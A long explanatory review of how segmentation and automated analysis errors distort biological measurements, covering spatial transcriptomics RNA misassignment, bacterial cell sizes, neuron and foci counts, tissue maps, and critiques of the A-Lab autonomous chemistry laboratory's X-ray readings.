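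The team also stained some of the same tissue for proteins, which are less prone to spill into neighboring cells. One stain marked killer T cells and another marked tumor cells. RNA specific to tumor cells appeared inside cells stained as T cells. Some of these T cells appeared to contain so much of it that the software classified them as tumor cells. Misassigned RNA can therefore change how many cells of each type a study reports and what those cells seem to be doing.

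To avoid the disputed boundary, a cautious laboratory might count only the RNA inside the nucleus. Bilous and colleagues found that this reduced contamination but did not eliminate it. Data from a newer Xenium panel of about 5,000 genes looked much cleaner, but that panel detects fewer molecules per gene, so the test may have been less able to find contamination there.

Repeating the experiment would not have revealed the problem. Neighboring slices of the same tissue have nearly the same arrangement of cells, so they would also have nearly the same misassigned molecules. The slices gave almost identical results, which is normally a good sign but here could reflect the same errors in each slice.

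Misassignment can also hide a real effect. Analysts usually report each gene's RNA as a share of all the RNA in a cell. In the earlier example, a gene with two molecules would make up 5% of the T cell's own 40 molecules, but only 2.8% of the total once 32 tumor molecules are added. T cells near a tumor would then seem to use the gene less than T cells far away, even if there were no difference, and a real increase near the tumor could be missed.

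Something like this may have happened in the lung tumors. Before correction, T cells near tumor cells appeared to use genes typical of tumors and of the tissue lining the lungs. After correction, these false signals disappeared, and the T cells showed stronger signs of exhaustion, a state in which they lose much of their ability to fight. Earlier studies had also found exhausted T cells near tumors, which makes the corrected result more believable.

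Misdrawn boundaries probably distort a map of the main cell types much less than a list of genes that one cell type expresses differently in different places. Danaher considers misassignment a mostly ignorable source of noise in many analyses, and Bilous and colleagues found similar proportions of cell types when they ran different gene panels on neighboring slices.

### Impossible gene pairs

Nobody knows the true RNA content of each cell in a tissue, so a laboratory can check its table only indirectly, such as by looking for RNA combinations that should not occur in the same cell. The gene *CD8A* is typical of killer T cells, and *EPCAM* is typical of many tumor cells. If the table has many cells with RNA from both, then either the tissue contains very strange cells or the software has assigned molecules to the wrong cells.

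The mutually exclusive co-expression rate can help detect RNA assigned to the wrong cell. The analyst uses single-cell sequencing data to find pairs of genes that are almost never expressed in the same cell, then measures how often their RNA appears together in cells in the spatial data. In a simple version, if 1,000 cells contain RNA from at least one gene of a pair and 80 contain RNA from both, the rate is 8%. If the rate in the sequencing data is 0.5%, most of those 80 cells probably contain misassigned RNA.

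A 2026 preprint, *CRISP enables comparisons of image-based spatial transcriptomic segmentation quality across ten organs*, used this kind of check to compare five segmentation methods on ten mouse tissues. Methods that captured more RNA also tended to mix more of it between cells, and the size of this trade-off depended on the tissue. A laboratory therefore can't choose a method by purity alone, because shrinking every outline could produce a nearly pure table but discard most of the data. ProSeg did best on average, though its lead varied between tissues.

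Bilous and colleagues also found that ProSeg outperformed the other segmentation methods they tried. The agreement is encouraging, but both comparisons may have favored ProSeg, because they judged cell outlines partly by how well the outlines separated RNA from different cell types, and ProSeg uses the positions of RNA molecules to draw its outlines. It could have an advantage even if its outlines don't match the real edges of the cells.

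Impossible pairs reveal only some of the mixing, because two neighboring T cells can exchange RNA without creating such a pair. The rate of impossible pairs also indicates little about genes that both cell types express, for which a false result would be most believable.

Cell types in the Xenium data overlapped more than they should have, possibly because the panels contained too few genes to tell them apart. Bilous and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the Xenium data with data from single-nucleus sequencing, which reads RNA from loose nuclei, using the same 194 genes for both. The cell types still separated clearly in the single-nucleus data but less clearly in the Xenium data, so a shortage of genes can't be the whole explanation. Assigning RNA to the wrong cells would explain the difference, because a loose nucleus has no neighbors to pick up RNA from.

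### What the corrections do

The simplest correction is to leave some genes out. Danaher recommends comparing a gene's average count inside T cells with its average count in the surrounding cells. If the count is far higher in the surrounding cells, most of the count inside the T cells is probably contamination, and Danaher recommends not testing that gene in T cells. This prevents many false findings, but the laboratory cannot learn about those genes in T cells.

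For the remaining genes, Danaher suggests adding the gene's expression in neighboring cells to the model as a stand-in for the missing term. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Two T cells with identical neighbors can receive different amounts of stray RNA, so expression in the neighbors only roughly indicates how much leaked in. Regression underestimates the effect of a variable that is measured imprecisely, so some of the contamination stays in the estimate of *b*₁.

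Other tools try to clean the table itself:

| Tool | How it finds misassigned RNA | What it does with it | When it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CellAdmix | Looks in small patches of tissue for gene patterns typical of another cell type | Removes it | A real pattern within a cell resembles another cell type |
| SPLIT | Treats a cell as a mixture of two types from a reference dataset | Removes the second type's share | The reference lacks a cell type or state |
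| FastReseg | Scores how well each molecule fits the cell it is in | Moves it to a cell where it fits better | A cell really does use an unexpected gene |
| MisTIC | Estimates how much RNA came from neighboring cells | Removes it | RNA spreads differently from how the model assumes |

Mitchel and colleagues' program CellAdmix matches local gene patterns to cell types and deletes molecules from cells where their pattern doesn't belong, according to its guide, kharchenkolab's *cellAdmix*. A typical target would be a small cluster of tumor RNA at the edge of a T cell. The 2026 paper compares this to a routine step in single-cell sequencing, in which analysts discard readings from two cells stuck together.

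SPLIT, which Bilous and colleagues developed, divides each gene's molecules between the two cell types in the mixture. In simplified form, the share it keeps for the main type is

share kept = *w*₁*m*₁ / (*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂)

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the estimated proportions of the cell's RNA that come from each type, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the gene's share of all RNA in each type, according to the reference. Suppose a cell's RNA is estimated to be 70% from a T cell and 30% from a tumor cell, and a gene makes up 0.01% of the RNA in reference T cells and 1% in reference tumor cells. SPLIT would keep about 2% of that gene's molecules. If the gene were equally common in both types, it would keep 70%.

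This works well if the reference T cells resemble the ones in the tissue. But if T cells near a tumor had really switched on a gene that the tumor also uses, and the reference T cells had not, SPLIT would remove most of the evidence. Bilous and colleagues had a related problem with dividing tumor cells, which were missing from their reference. The software often treated them as ordinary tumor cells contaminated by dividing immune cells. SPLIT has an option that avoids this by correcting a cell only if the supposed source of contamination is common nearby.

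SPLIT also normally keeps the RNA of the cell type that dominates the mixture. If a T cell contains so much tumor RNA that the software classifies it as a tumor cell, SPLIT would remove the T cell's own RNA. An optional step can change the cell's type based on its neighborhood, but the developers describe it as a simple procedure that could be improved.

In its developers' tests, SPLIT separated cell types most clearly, and combining it with ProSeg gave the greatest overall improvement. Two competing tools, ResolVI and ovrlpy, also reduced contamination, but they removed so much RNA that many cells were left empty or nearly empty. SPLIT's corrected data also most closely resembled single-nucleus data, which the team acknowledges was expected because SPLIT uses such data to make its corrections. The comparison did not include CellAdmix, FastReseg or MisTIC.

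*Using transcripts to refine image based cell segmentation with FastReseg* (Wu, Beechem and Danaher, 2025) describes a tool from Bruker that uses RNA to improve the cell outlines drawn by an image-based model. FastReseg reassigns molecules only in cells that it flags as likely errors. Moving a misassigned molecule, rather than deleting it, returns the RNA to the cell that lost it, but a wrong move corrupts the data for two cells instead of one.

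*MisTIC* reports a test on synthetic data in which some molecules had been deliberately misassigned. The tool removed most of the misplaced molecules and few of the correct ones. Synthetic tests tend to favor tools that share the simulation's assumptions, so it's hard to know how well the tool would work on real tissue.

### Contaminated data and published claims

Finding misassigned RNA in a public dataset does not prove that the original paper was wrong. The researchers may have used the data only to map cell types, excluded the affected genes, or confirmed their main result in another way. The re-analyses show that a standard analysis of cell state would give wrong results on these data. To overturn a particular claim, someone would have to repeat the analysis behind it with a correction and find that the result no longer holds.

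*The good, the bad, and the ugly*, a 2026 review, describes a computer analysis of protein images of the pancreas that identified "transitional β-cells", apparently an intermediate form of the cells that make insulin. When people checked these cells by hand, they found that 94% were actually several cells that the software had merged into one.

Some teams accounted for misassignment well before the large re-analyses appeared. *Single cell spatial transcriptomic profiling of childhood-onset lupus nephritis reveals complex interactions* (Danaher, Hasle and colleagues, 2023) studied 447,892 kidney cells from children with lupus and from two children without it. The team left out genes at high risk of contamination from neighboring cells and included a contamination term in its models of the remaining genes.

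They found that macrophages inside the kidney's filtering units used different genes from macrophages elsewhere in the kidney. The team looked at the RNA in enlarged images, then made a score from the 15 genes with the largest increases. In an earlier dataset of loose kidney cells, the score was high in two groups of macrophages. Loose cells can't pick up RNA through misdrawn outlines, so misassignment alone is unlikely to have produced the pattern.

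*Dissecting the immune suppressive human prostate tumor microenvironment*, also from 2023, used a method that captures RNA on tiny beads instead of photographing it. Even beads that seemed to hold a single cell type could carry RNA from neighboring cells, so before comparing regions, the team subtracted differences that this contamination could explain. *Single-cell Spatial Transcriptional Profiling Uncovers Heterogeneous Cellular Responses to Pathogenic Tau*, a 2025 study of mouse brains, included in its model each gene's total expression in cells of other types within 50 µm, giving closer cells more weight. These studies show that researchers could have corrected for the problem earlier, although Danaher points out that this kind of correction leaves some bias.

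### Why there is still no gold standard

Developers of several competing tools, including CellAdmix, SPLIT and ProSeg, co-wrote *The Challenge of Cell Segmentation in Spatially Resolved Transcriptomics*. They describe segmentation as a central unresolved problem and do not think any current method is broadly adequate. This is a fairly strong admission from people who might be expected to promote their own tools, though they also have an interest in more funding for the field.

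The main difficulty in testing tools that draw cell boundaries is the lack of a gold standard, a dataset in which the right answer is known. People can draw outlines by hand, but no one can look at a crowded tissue and say which cell each of several hundred molecules came from. One alternative is to place loose, intact cells on a slide in a single layer, so that their outlines are clear. But such a slide lacks the overlapping cells that make real tissue difficult, so a tool that passes this test could still fail in a tumor.

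Single-cell sequencing is also an imperfect standard. Breaking up a tissue can change which genes its cells use, and some cell types survive the process better than others. The paper describes protein stains on the same tissue as the closest thing to a direct check. But no set of stains marks every cell type, and even good membrane stains often fail to show where one cell ends and the next begins.

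Comparisons between segmentation tools can be unfair because many tools have settings that users must adjust for each tissue, and a tool can score higher because someone spent more time adjusting it. Newer versions have often replaced the tested ones by the time a comparison is published. The proposed remedy is shared datasets and continuously updated comparisons that score the accuracy of cell outlines separately from the assignment of RNA to cells.

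Bilous and colleagues also worry that foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers are starting to train on spatial data, may be especially vulnerable to these errors. Such models are often trained to predict a cell's hidden gene expression from the surrounding cells. If some of the hidden cell's RNA actually came from those neighbors, a model can improve its predictions by learning how RNA leaks between cells, and its score on the task would not show whether it had learned leakage or real biology.

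## What has gone wrong in cell counts, cell sizes and tissue maps?

A typical rod-shaped bacterium is about 1 µm wide, only about twice the wavelength of the green light a microscope might use to photograph it. Its image is a blur without a sharp edge, so its measured width depends on where a person or a model places the edge. In *Quantitative microbiology with widefield microscopy*, Hardo, Li and Bakshi (2024) tested how wrong that placement can be. They used SyMBac, a program that simulates microscope images of bacteria, so they knew the true size of every simulated cell.

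### Bacteria without a visible edge

Diffraction and projection hide a bacterium's true edge in a microscope image. Diffraction, the spreading of light in the microscope, turns every glowing point into a fuzzy spot. Projection occurs because a bacterium is about as thick as the layer the microscope has in focus, so light from its top, middle and bottom lands in one flat image. The cell has its full width only in the middle, so the narrower slices above and below make its edge appear further in than it is.

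If a dye marks the cell's membrane, both effects make the cell look too narrow. In the simulations, measuring between the two bright lines of the membrane made a 1 µm cell about 20% too narrow and a 0.5 µm cell about 40% too narrow. A mutation that halved the width from 1 µm to 0.5 µm would therefore appear to reduce it by 63%, from 0.8 µm to 0.3 µm. The color of the dye also matters, because longer wavelengths blur more. When the team stained the same layer of 137 real *E. coli* cells with a blue dye and a red one, the cells measured significantly narrower in red.

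Hardo and colleagues then asked people to outline cells in synthetic images. The outlines varied a lot from person to person, but they were consistently too small, which the team attributes to projection. Adding annotators would not correct this bias, because the same blur affects all their outlines. A model trained on these outlines could reproduce them perfectly and still underestimate the size of every cell.

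The team also tested Omnipose, a widely used model for outlining bacteria, on real *E. coli*. To find the true width, they packed cells side by side without gaps, so that the width of a patch gave the average width of its cells, 0.94 µm. The standard Omnipose model measured 1.2 µm, 28% too wide. Because a rod's volume depends on the square of its width, this would make the volume about 63% too large.

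Omnipose overestimated cell size, whereas the annotators underestimated it, so the model had not simply learned their error. Hardo and colleagues concluded that its training data contained outlines that were too large. Omnipose also drew larger outlines around isolated cells than around clustered ones, so a comparison of sparse and crowded bacteria could show a false difference in size. After the team retrained Omnipose on synthetic images with known edges, it measured 0.94 µm. The team had matched these images to its own experiment, so a laboratory with a different microscope would probably need to make its own images.

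Even with perfect outlines, biologists could mismeasure a cell's brightness, which they use to estimate how much of a protein it contains. In the simulations, only 30% of an isolated cell's light stayed inside its outline. In a colony, each cell also receives stray light from its neighbors. Real cells in clusters of more than 50 looked about three times as bright as isolated cells, although the way the team prepared them meant they should have had the same contents. Someone unaware of the stray light could conclude that bacteria switch on a gene when they grow in clusters. Keeping the cells more than 10 µm apart reduced the stray light to about 1%.

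Hardo and colleagues did not re-analyze earlier studies, so they did not show that any particular published conclusion was wrong.

### When experts disagree about what to count

Annotators can also disagree about which objects are present. Segebarth, Griebel and colleagues studied this in *On the objectivity, reliability, and validity of deep learning enabled bioimage analyses* (2020), using cFOS, a protein that neurons make after being active. Neuroscientists count nuclei containing cFOS to find out which parts of the brain responded to an experience. Some of these nuclei barely stand out from the background, so each annotator has to decide which are bright enough to count. Five experts marked the same images of the mouse hippocampus. Their agreement was only "fair" on a standard scale, and they disagreed most about the dimmest nuclei.

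The team trained four models on the labels of each of the five experts. It used all 20 models to compare mice that had stayed in their home cages with mice that had returned to a familiar box, where some had earlier received electric shocks. In the CA1 region of the hippocampus, every model detected more cFOS nuclei in the mice that had returned to the box. All 36 models trained on a consensus of the five experts also detected a significant increase in the brightness of those nuclei, but the four trained on expert 1's labels did not, so a laboratory that relied on expert 1 would have reported no change in brightness.

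An annotator's habits can have this effect in several ways. For example, if someone marks only bright nuclei in every image, the average brightness of the marked nuclei hardly changes.

The team built the consensus with a program that estimates how reliable each annotator is and combines the labels accordingly. Groups of four consensus models gave the most consistent results, but these could still be wrong, because the consensus would miss faint nuclei if all five experts overlooked them. Relying on a single expert's labels did limited damage. In each of 30 comparisons, the majority verdict of the single-expert models matched that of the consensus models, though no single-expert model matched it in all 30.

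Segebarth and colleagues repeated the exercise with images from four other laboratories, each with a manual count by its own expert. The table gives the second group's count divided by the first group's.

| Comparison | Manual count | Consensus models trained from scratch | Consensus models adapted from the first dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse thalamus, early and late recall of a fear | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.68 |
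| Mouse amygdala, controls and mice that had unlearned a fear | 3.92 | 2.26 | 1.85 |
| Mouse frontal cortex, controls and mice that responded to a drug treatment | 1.83 | 1.96 | 2.07 |
| Zebrafish hindbrain, normal fish and fish with a gene suppressed | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Every method found a statistically significant difference in the same direction, but the methods did not always agree on its size. In the amygdala, the number of cFOS nuclei almost quadrupled by the expert's count and roughly doubled by the models' counts, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

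Some of the same researchers later turned the consensus approach into a tool called *deepflash2*, which other laboratories have used. For *Vestibular nucleus stimulation for ameliorating locomotor dynamics in a Parkinsonian mouse model* (2026), three people labeled 27 images and the team trained a group of five models. For the most part, the models matched the estimated consensus at least as well as the individual labelers did.

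Experts still disagree a great deal on harder material. *DNAi*, another 2026 paper, describes a tool for images of stretched DNA fibers, which show how cells copy their DNA. Four experts marked a combined 225 distinct fibers in 20 images, but all four agreed on only 46. The average expert marked 56% of the 225. Some of those may not be real fibers, so the average expert didn't necessarily miss 44% of the real ones. Even so, a model's score could depend heavily on whose labels the developers used to test it.

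### Half the neurons, with an excellent correlation

Counts from brain slices, like those from other tissue, favor larger cells, and *Scaling up cell-counting efforts in neuroscience through semi-automated methods* (2023) points out that one cell can also appear in two slices. The standard remedy is stereology, in which a person focuses up and down through a thick slice, counts the neurons that come into focus inside small boxes placed by a random sampling scheme, and scales up the count.

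*Stereology neuron counts correlate with deep learning estimates* (Oltmer, Rosenblum and colleagues, 2023) compared stereology with a Cellpose pipeline on the same slices of hippocampus from seven people. Stereology gave about 870,000 neurons and the pipeline about 470,000.

Two common checks would have missed this. The pipeline's outlines matched people's outlines with an average Dice score of 0.65, about the same as the 0.64 between different people's outlines. The two sets of counts had a correlation of 0.97 across nine regions of the hippocampus.

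The team reported the shortfall and suggested several causes. The pipeline worked on flat images and counted overlapping neurons as one. It also missed some neurons in dense areas. A filter meant to remove other cell types and neuron fragments discarded about a quarter of the outlined objects. Without it, the total would still have been 27% below the stereology count.

Oltmer and colleagues concluded that the pipeline preserved the relative numbers of neurons in different regions, but their averages support this only roughly. The table shows the average count in each slice for five of the nine regions.

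| Region | Stereology | Cellpose pipeline | Pipeline as share of stereology |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA1 | 8,799 | 5,014 | 57% |
| CA2 | 1,068 | 478 | 45% |
| CA3 | 2,595 | 1,076 | 41% |
| CA4 | 2,159 | 1,270 | 59% |
| Subiculum | 7,619 | 4,423 | 58% |

CA3 had 20% more neurons than CA4 by stereology but 15% fewer by the pipeline's count. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the reversal shows that a correlation of 0.97 does not guarantee that the two methods agree on which region has more neurons. The 0.97 is a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the regions from smallest to largest. Most of the regions differ so much in size that even a poor counter would put them in nearly the right order.

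The team hopes to use the pipeline to track neuron death in Alzheimer's disease. If the disease thins out a dense region, the pipeline might underestimate the loss, just as merged nuclei would have hidden part of the loss in the mouse arteries.

Stereology can also over- or underestimate the total when cells are unevenly spread, according to *Deep learning-based image analysis identifies a DAT-negative subpopulation of dopaminergic neurons* (2023). Oltmer and colleagues used only about ten boxes per region, so sampling error in the stereology may explain some of the variation in the table.

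Automated counts can correlate less well with a reference method and still give a more accurate comparison between groups. *Novel image analysis tool for rapid screening of cell morphology* (2023) compared automated counts with stereology for a type of immune cell in the brains of injured and uninjured animals. The correlation was only 0.58, but the injured animals had 2.4 times as many of these cells by stereology and 2.5 times as many by the software's count.

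### Spots of DNA damage and bacterial colonies

When radiation breaks both strands of a cell's DNA, repair proteins gather at the break and form spots called foci, which researchers count to measure the damage (*AI-based methods for the assessment of DNA damage and repair mechanisms*, 2026). Foci are much smaller than nuclei, and they can be dim or overlap.

A 2023 study, *Nanomaterial genotoxicity evaluation using the high-throughput p53-binding protein 1 (53BP1) assay*, found an average of six foci per nucleus with an automated microscope and a stain for a marker called γH2AX. Its authors noticed that an earlier study had found 15 after the same dose of radiation. They suspected that their system had missed some foci, either because the software couldn't pick them out from a bright background or because the microscope didn't capture those out of focus. A second marker supported this suspicion,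 because it gave eight foci per nucleus when they had expected it to give fewer than γH2AX. The two studies differed in other ways too, so missed foci may not explain the whole gap.

Foci are also more likely to overlap when there are more of them. Hardo and colleagues simulated a similar problem in counting single glowing molecules inside a bacterium. Two molecules looked like one only about 5% of the time, but with 15 molecules the count was 40% too low. As with crowded nuclei, the overlap would hide part of a real increase.

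*SimplySmart_v1, a new tool for the analysis of DNA damage* (2024) may contain an error that differs between groups. The tool's counts of foci agreed with manual counts in untreated neurons but differed significantly in neurons treated with a drug that breaks DNA. The main conclusion held because both methods showed a clear increase in damage, with the tool's average rising from 3.9 foci per untreated neuron to 8.0 per treated neuron.

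People also find some samples harder than others. In *A New Tool to Decrease Interobserver Variability in Biomarker Annotation* (2025), three researchers marked which small areas of brain tumor tissue showed DNA damage. In an unirradiated sample with uniformly low staining, they marked 9.4%, 9.4% and 11.3% of the areas. They agreed much less when the staining was uneven, as in tissue collected six hours after radiation.

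Sometimes the error cancels out. *AutoFoci, an automated high-throughput foci detection approach* (2018) reported foci counts from more than 600,000 cells by software and about 50,000 by eye. The two methods gave different totals for the same samples, but very similar numbers for the extra foci caused by radiation. This would be expected if a method adds or misses about the same number of foci in irradiated and unirradiated cells.

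Microbiologists face a similar task when they count the bacterial colonies that grow on a plate. *Artificial Intelligence for Microbial Colony Analysis*, an October 2026 review, reports that older automated counters often do worse when colonies overlap. Some errors also depend on the species. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases pigments that change the color of the surrounding gel, which can interfere with software that separates colonies from the background by brightness.

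Newer colony-counting systems can do well on suitable plates. *Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Colony Counting System Across Multiple Culture Media* (2026) found close agreement with manual counts across many densities and colony shapes. But the plates were standardized and each held a pure culture, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform on messier samples.

### Errors in published outlines

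Errors can remain in published datasets, which other researchers may then use to train or test new models. *MorphoNet 2.0* (Gallean, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for inspecting and correcting three-dimensional cell outlines, and its use on five published datasets.

One dataset showed the growing tip of a thale cress plant, with about 1,800 cells in the last image. The original outlines came from an older program, MARS-ALT. Cells in this tissue are normally similar in size, so the team colored each outline by volume and looked for outliers. Deep in the tissue, where the image was poor, they found a region with 20 oversized outlines, each of which appeared to contain several real cells. When they outlined the region again, they got 98 new cells, about 5% of the total. The oversized outlines had made it harder to track cells accurately over time.

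Simply switching to a newer model would have caused a different problem, because a standard Cellpose model split the plant cells into many tiny pieces. The team trained it further on MARS-ALT's better outlines from earlier images, but it still split some cells near the surface. They therefore used the retrained model only in the faulty region and kept the original outlines elsewhere. *Segmentation Matters*, a 2025 preprint on human sensory neurons, also found that different models made different kinds of errors, even after careful tuning.

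Another of the five datasets, which shows a developing beetle embryo, came from a public competition for cell-tracking software. Its reference outlines combined the results of up to 16 algorithms. Gallean and colleagues compared these outlines with 181 nuclei that an expert had tracked by hand and found that about 6% of the nuclei had no outline. They also found eight misplaced outlines and 56 cases of splitting. A model tested against this reference could lose points for correctly outlining the nuclei it omits.

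The most misleading error was in a sea squirt embryo, whose left and right halves develop almost as mirror images. The software outlined two newly divided cells as one, so the parent cell seemed to divide later than its counterpart on the other side. The team wanted to use this dataset to study natural variation in the timing of cell division, so the false delay would have looked like a finding. The data had looked accurate when inspected by eye, but the team found the error by comparing each cell with its mirror image.

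Gallean and colleagues set out to correct the datasets rather than to retest the original papers, so their work doesn't show whether any published conclusion was wrong.

### Tissue maps built from misdrawn cells

Outlines also matter for protein maps of tissue, which might show, for example, which immune cells have entered a tumor. Miao and colleagues made such maps of the intestine with six models.

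*Effects of segmentation errors on downstream-analysis in highly-multiplexed tissue imaging* (Bruhns, Schleicher and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors in the outlines affect such a map. The researchers took a good set of outlines, covering about 235,000 cells from one patient with liver cancer, and shifted, rotated, resized and skewed each outline by a random amount. They made four levels of damage, with F1 scores of 100, 90, 80 and 70. The F1 score combines missed and false cells, and it counted an outline as correct if its intersection over union with the original was at least 0.5. A score of 100 could therefore include damaged outlines, as long as each still overlapped its original reasonably well.

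The team first looked at each cell's nearest neighbors, the cells with the most similar protein levels rather than the closest cells in the tissue. Many programs use these neighbors to sort cells into groups. Even at a score of 100, the original and damaged data shared less than half of each cell's neighbors on average, and the overlap shrank further as the damage increased.

They then sorted the cells into groups with two standard methods and scored the agreement with the original groups on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. With *k*-means, agreement ranged from 0.9 for mild damage and few groups to 0.5 for severe damage and many groups. With Leiden, which is very common in this field, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.43.

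Assigning named cell types was also unreliable. Balanced accuracy stayed below 0.8 at every level. This measure averages the share of a type's cells that the software recognizes and the share of other cells it correctly excludes. At a score of 90, which the team considers typical of the best current tools, the software assigned a different type to 12% of cells. Nearly 5% of cells got a type from a different branch of the family tree of cells. For example, the software labeled 4% of one group of immune cells as ordinary liver cells.

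A laboratory that checked its summary statistics would probably not have noticed these changes, because average cell size, overall protein levels and the correlations between proteins stayed almost the same. When the team trained a program to tell the damaged data from the original, it did only slightly better than guessing.

The experiment used one patient's tissue and tested only one kind of error, random damage to each cell's outline. The team removed wrongly merged cells before the analysis, so the results don't cover one of the most common real errors. They also didn't retest any published finding, though they point to a proposed test for predicting who will benefit from immunotherapy, which relies on counts of three types of immune cell. Errors in those counts could lead doctors to overlook suitable patients.

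False groups appear in real maps. *Quality control for single-cell analysis of high-plex tissue profiles using CyLinter* (2024) examined a map in which software had sorted about 980,000 cells from a colorectal cancer into 22 groups. The team looked at images of cells from each group and found that clumps of stain had created two groups and lint fibers a third. Another group was a mix of B cells, T cells and supporting tissue.

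It can be hard to tell a false group of cells from a discovery. *Spatially organized lymphocytic microenvironments in high grade primary prostate tumors* (2025) reports dividing B cells that also seemed to contain TCF1, a protein the researchers had not expected there. These cells might belong to a recently identified type of B cell that renews itself. But they were in tightly packed clusters of immune cells, and the researchers say they can't rule out that the signal spilled over from neighboring cells.

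Better outlines would solve only part of this problem. *ImmuNet* (2024) used simulated images of dense tissue in which the researchers knew exactly which cell or cells had produced the signal in each pixel. Even with perfect outlines, sorting cells by type failed in dense areas. Where two cells overlap, one pixel can contain light from both, but ordinary segmentation assigns that pixel to at most one cell.

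## How reliable were an autonomous laboratory's readings of its own products?

Overlapping signals are also a problem in chemistry. A powder made in a furnace often contains several compounds, and the usual way of identifying them measures them all at once. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a robotic system called A-Lab makes such powders and uses trained models to work out what it has made.

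In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues announced in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that in 17 days A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. The team chose its targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. The targets were compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, or very nearly so, and that were missing from the main database of known inorganic crystals.

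### Identifying a powder with X-rays

In powder X-ray diffraction, an instrument shines X-rays of one wavelength at a powder and records how strongly they scatter at each angle. The atoms in a crystal repeat in a regular arrangement, so they form evenly spaced layers. X-rays scattered from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, which follow Bragg's law:

wavelength = 2 × layer spacing × sin(half the scattering angle)

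The result is a chart with sharp peaks. The peaks' positions show how far apart the layers are, and their heights depend on which atoms are where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. A mixture's pattern is the sum of its compounds' patterns, and two different compounds can have nearly the same pattern.

Chemists test a proposed identification with Rietveld refinement. The analyst chooses one or more candidate crystal structures, and software calculates the pattern they would produce. It then adjusts details such as the spacing of the atoms, the shape of the peaks and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern comes as close as possible to the measured one. A common score for the remaining mismatch is

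*R*wp = √[ Σ *w* (measured − calculated)² / Σ *w* (measured)² ]

The sums run over all the angles, and *w* gives more weight to the more precise readings. A lower score means a closer fit. But refinement can only fit the candidate structures that someone supplied, and a wrong structure with similar peaks can score well.

### How A-Lab read its own patterns

A-Lab scanned each powder for eight minutes, and a neural network then predicted which compounds it contained. The team trained a separate network for each target, using 200 simulated patterns for each candidate compound. The candidates were the target and known compounds of the relevant elements. The software ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of some connections switched off, and took the most common answer. The share of versions that agreed was the measure of confidence.

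A second program carried out the refinement and estimated what fraction of the powder's weight was the target. It had learned by trial and error, with a reward for lowering *R*wp and penalties for crashing or taking too many steps. In their supplement, Szymanski and colleagues report that they trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide. They tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, and it got the proportions about right. That is a narrow test for a program that had to handle targets spanning 33 elements.

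If the target made up more than half of the powder, A-Lab recorded a success and stopped. Otherwise it tried another recipe, if it had one left, using its record of which compounds had formed along the way. A misread pattern could therefore end a search too early or lead to a poor choice of the next recipe. People analyzed a pattern by hand only when the automated fit was poor.

### The four faults

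Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised "very serious problems" with the analysis on social media soon after the paper appeared. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then proposed that they examine the paper together. Their critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), came out in March 2024.

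The critics reconstructed the measurements by tracing the published graphs, which they acknowledge gave them lower-quality data than the originals. They published new fits for 11 compounds. For nearly all the others, they suggested known compounds that might explain the pattern. They found at least one of four faults in 35 of the 36 results that they list as full successes by A-Lab's standard.

| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
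|---|---|
| The fit is very poor and often misses strong peaks | 18 |
| The structure in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the metals are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| Other researchers had already reported the compound | 3 |

A poor fit can hide a large error in the estimated amounts. The published fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆, a target containing barium, zirconium and tin, left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues refitted the pattern with four known substances, which accounted for all the obvious peaks. They estimated that about 44% of the powder was a barium tin oxide without zirconium, about 35% was unreacted starting material, and only 21% had the target's composition. If they are right, A-Lab recorded a success when it should have kept looking for a better recipe.

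*R*wp doesn't separate serious problems from minor ones. Leeman and colleagues point out that an entirely unexplained peak can worsen the score as much as slightly wrong peak shapes. The unexplained peak may mean the whole structure is wrong, while the peak shapes hardly matter. A program that optimizes only the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Why ordered and disordered crystals look alike

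The most common of the four faults concerns how atoms share positions in a crystal. Suppose two metals, A and B, occupy the same kind of position in equal numbers. In an ordered crystal they follow a fixed pattern, such as alternating layers, while in a disordered crystal they are mixed at random, so on average every position is half A and half B.

Ordering can add peaks to the diffraction pattern, because the arrangement now takes longer to repeat. In the simplest case, the intensity of these extra peaks is proportional to

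(scattering strength of A − scattering strength of B)²

An atom's scattering strength depends mainly on its number of electrons. Nickel has 28 and antimony has 51, so ordering these two should produce clear extra peaks. Tin has 50, so ordering tin and antimony barely changes the pattern. The predicted pattern for one such A-Lab target, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, was almost identical to that of a known disordered compound related to the pigment Naples yellow. For another target, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would have revealed ordering lies at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

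Standard calculations put a whole atom at each position and can't easily represent a position that is half nickel and half antimony. The Materials Project therefore lists only ordered structures. If chemists know a compound only in its disordered form, its ordered version can appear in the database as a predicted compound that nobody has made. A search for compounds that haven't been made will tend to pick up many of these. Leeman and colleagues accept that an ordered version could count as a new material, but only if someone shows that the order is real.

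The problem also occurs outside A-Lab. Microsoft presented the compound TaCr₂O₆ as a demonstration of MatterGen, its model for proposing new materials, and chemists then made it in a disordered form. Juelsholt, in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026), concluded that the compound was not new.

### Two compounds worked through

One of A-Lab's targets was an oxide of zinc, nickel and antimony, Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂. The Materials Project predicted that the nickel and antimony would be ordered. That order should produce a very strong diffraction peak at 17.9°, from layers about half a nanometer apart, but the measured pattern has no such peak. Nickel and antimony scatter so differently that the missing peak is good evidence against the predicted order.

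The pattern matches a disordered version that another team reported in 2003. The structure file that Szymanski and colleagues published with their fit also had the nickel and antimony mixed at random, unlike the predicted structure.

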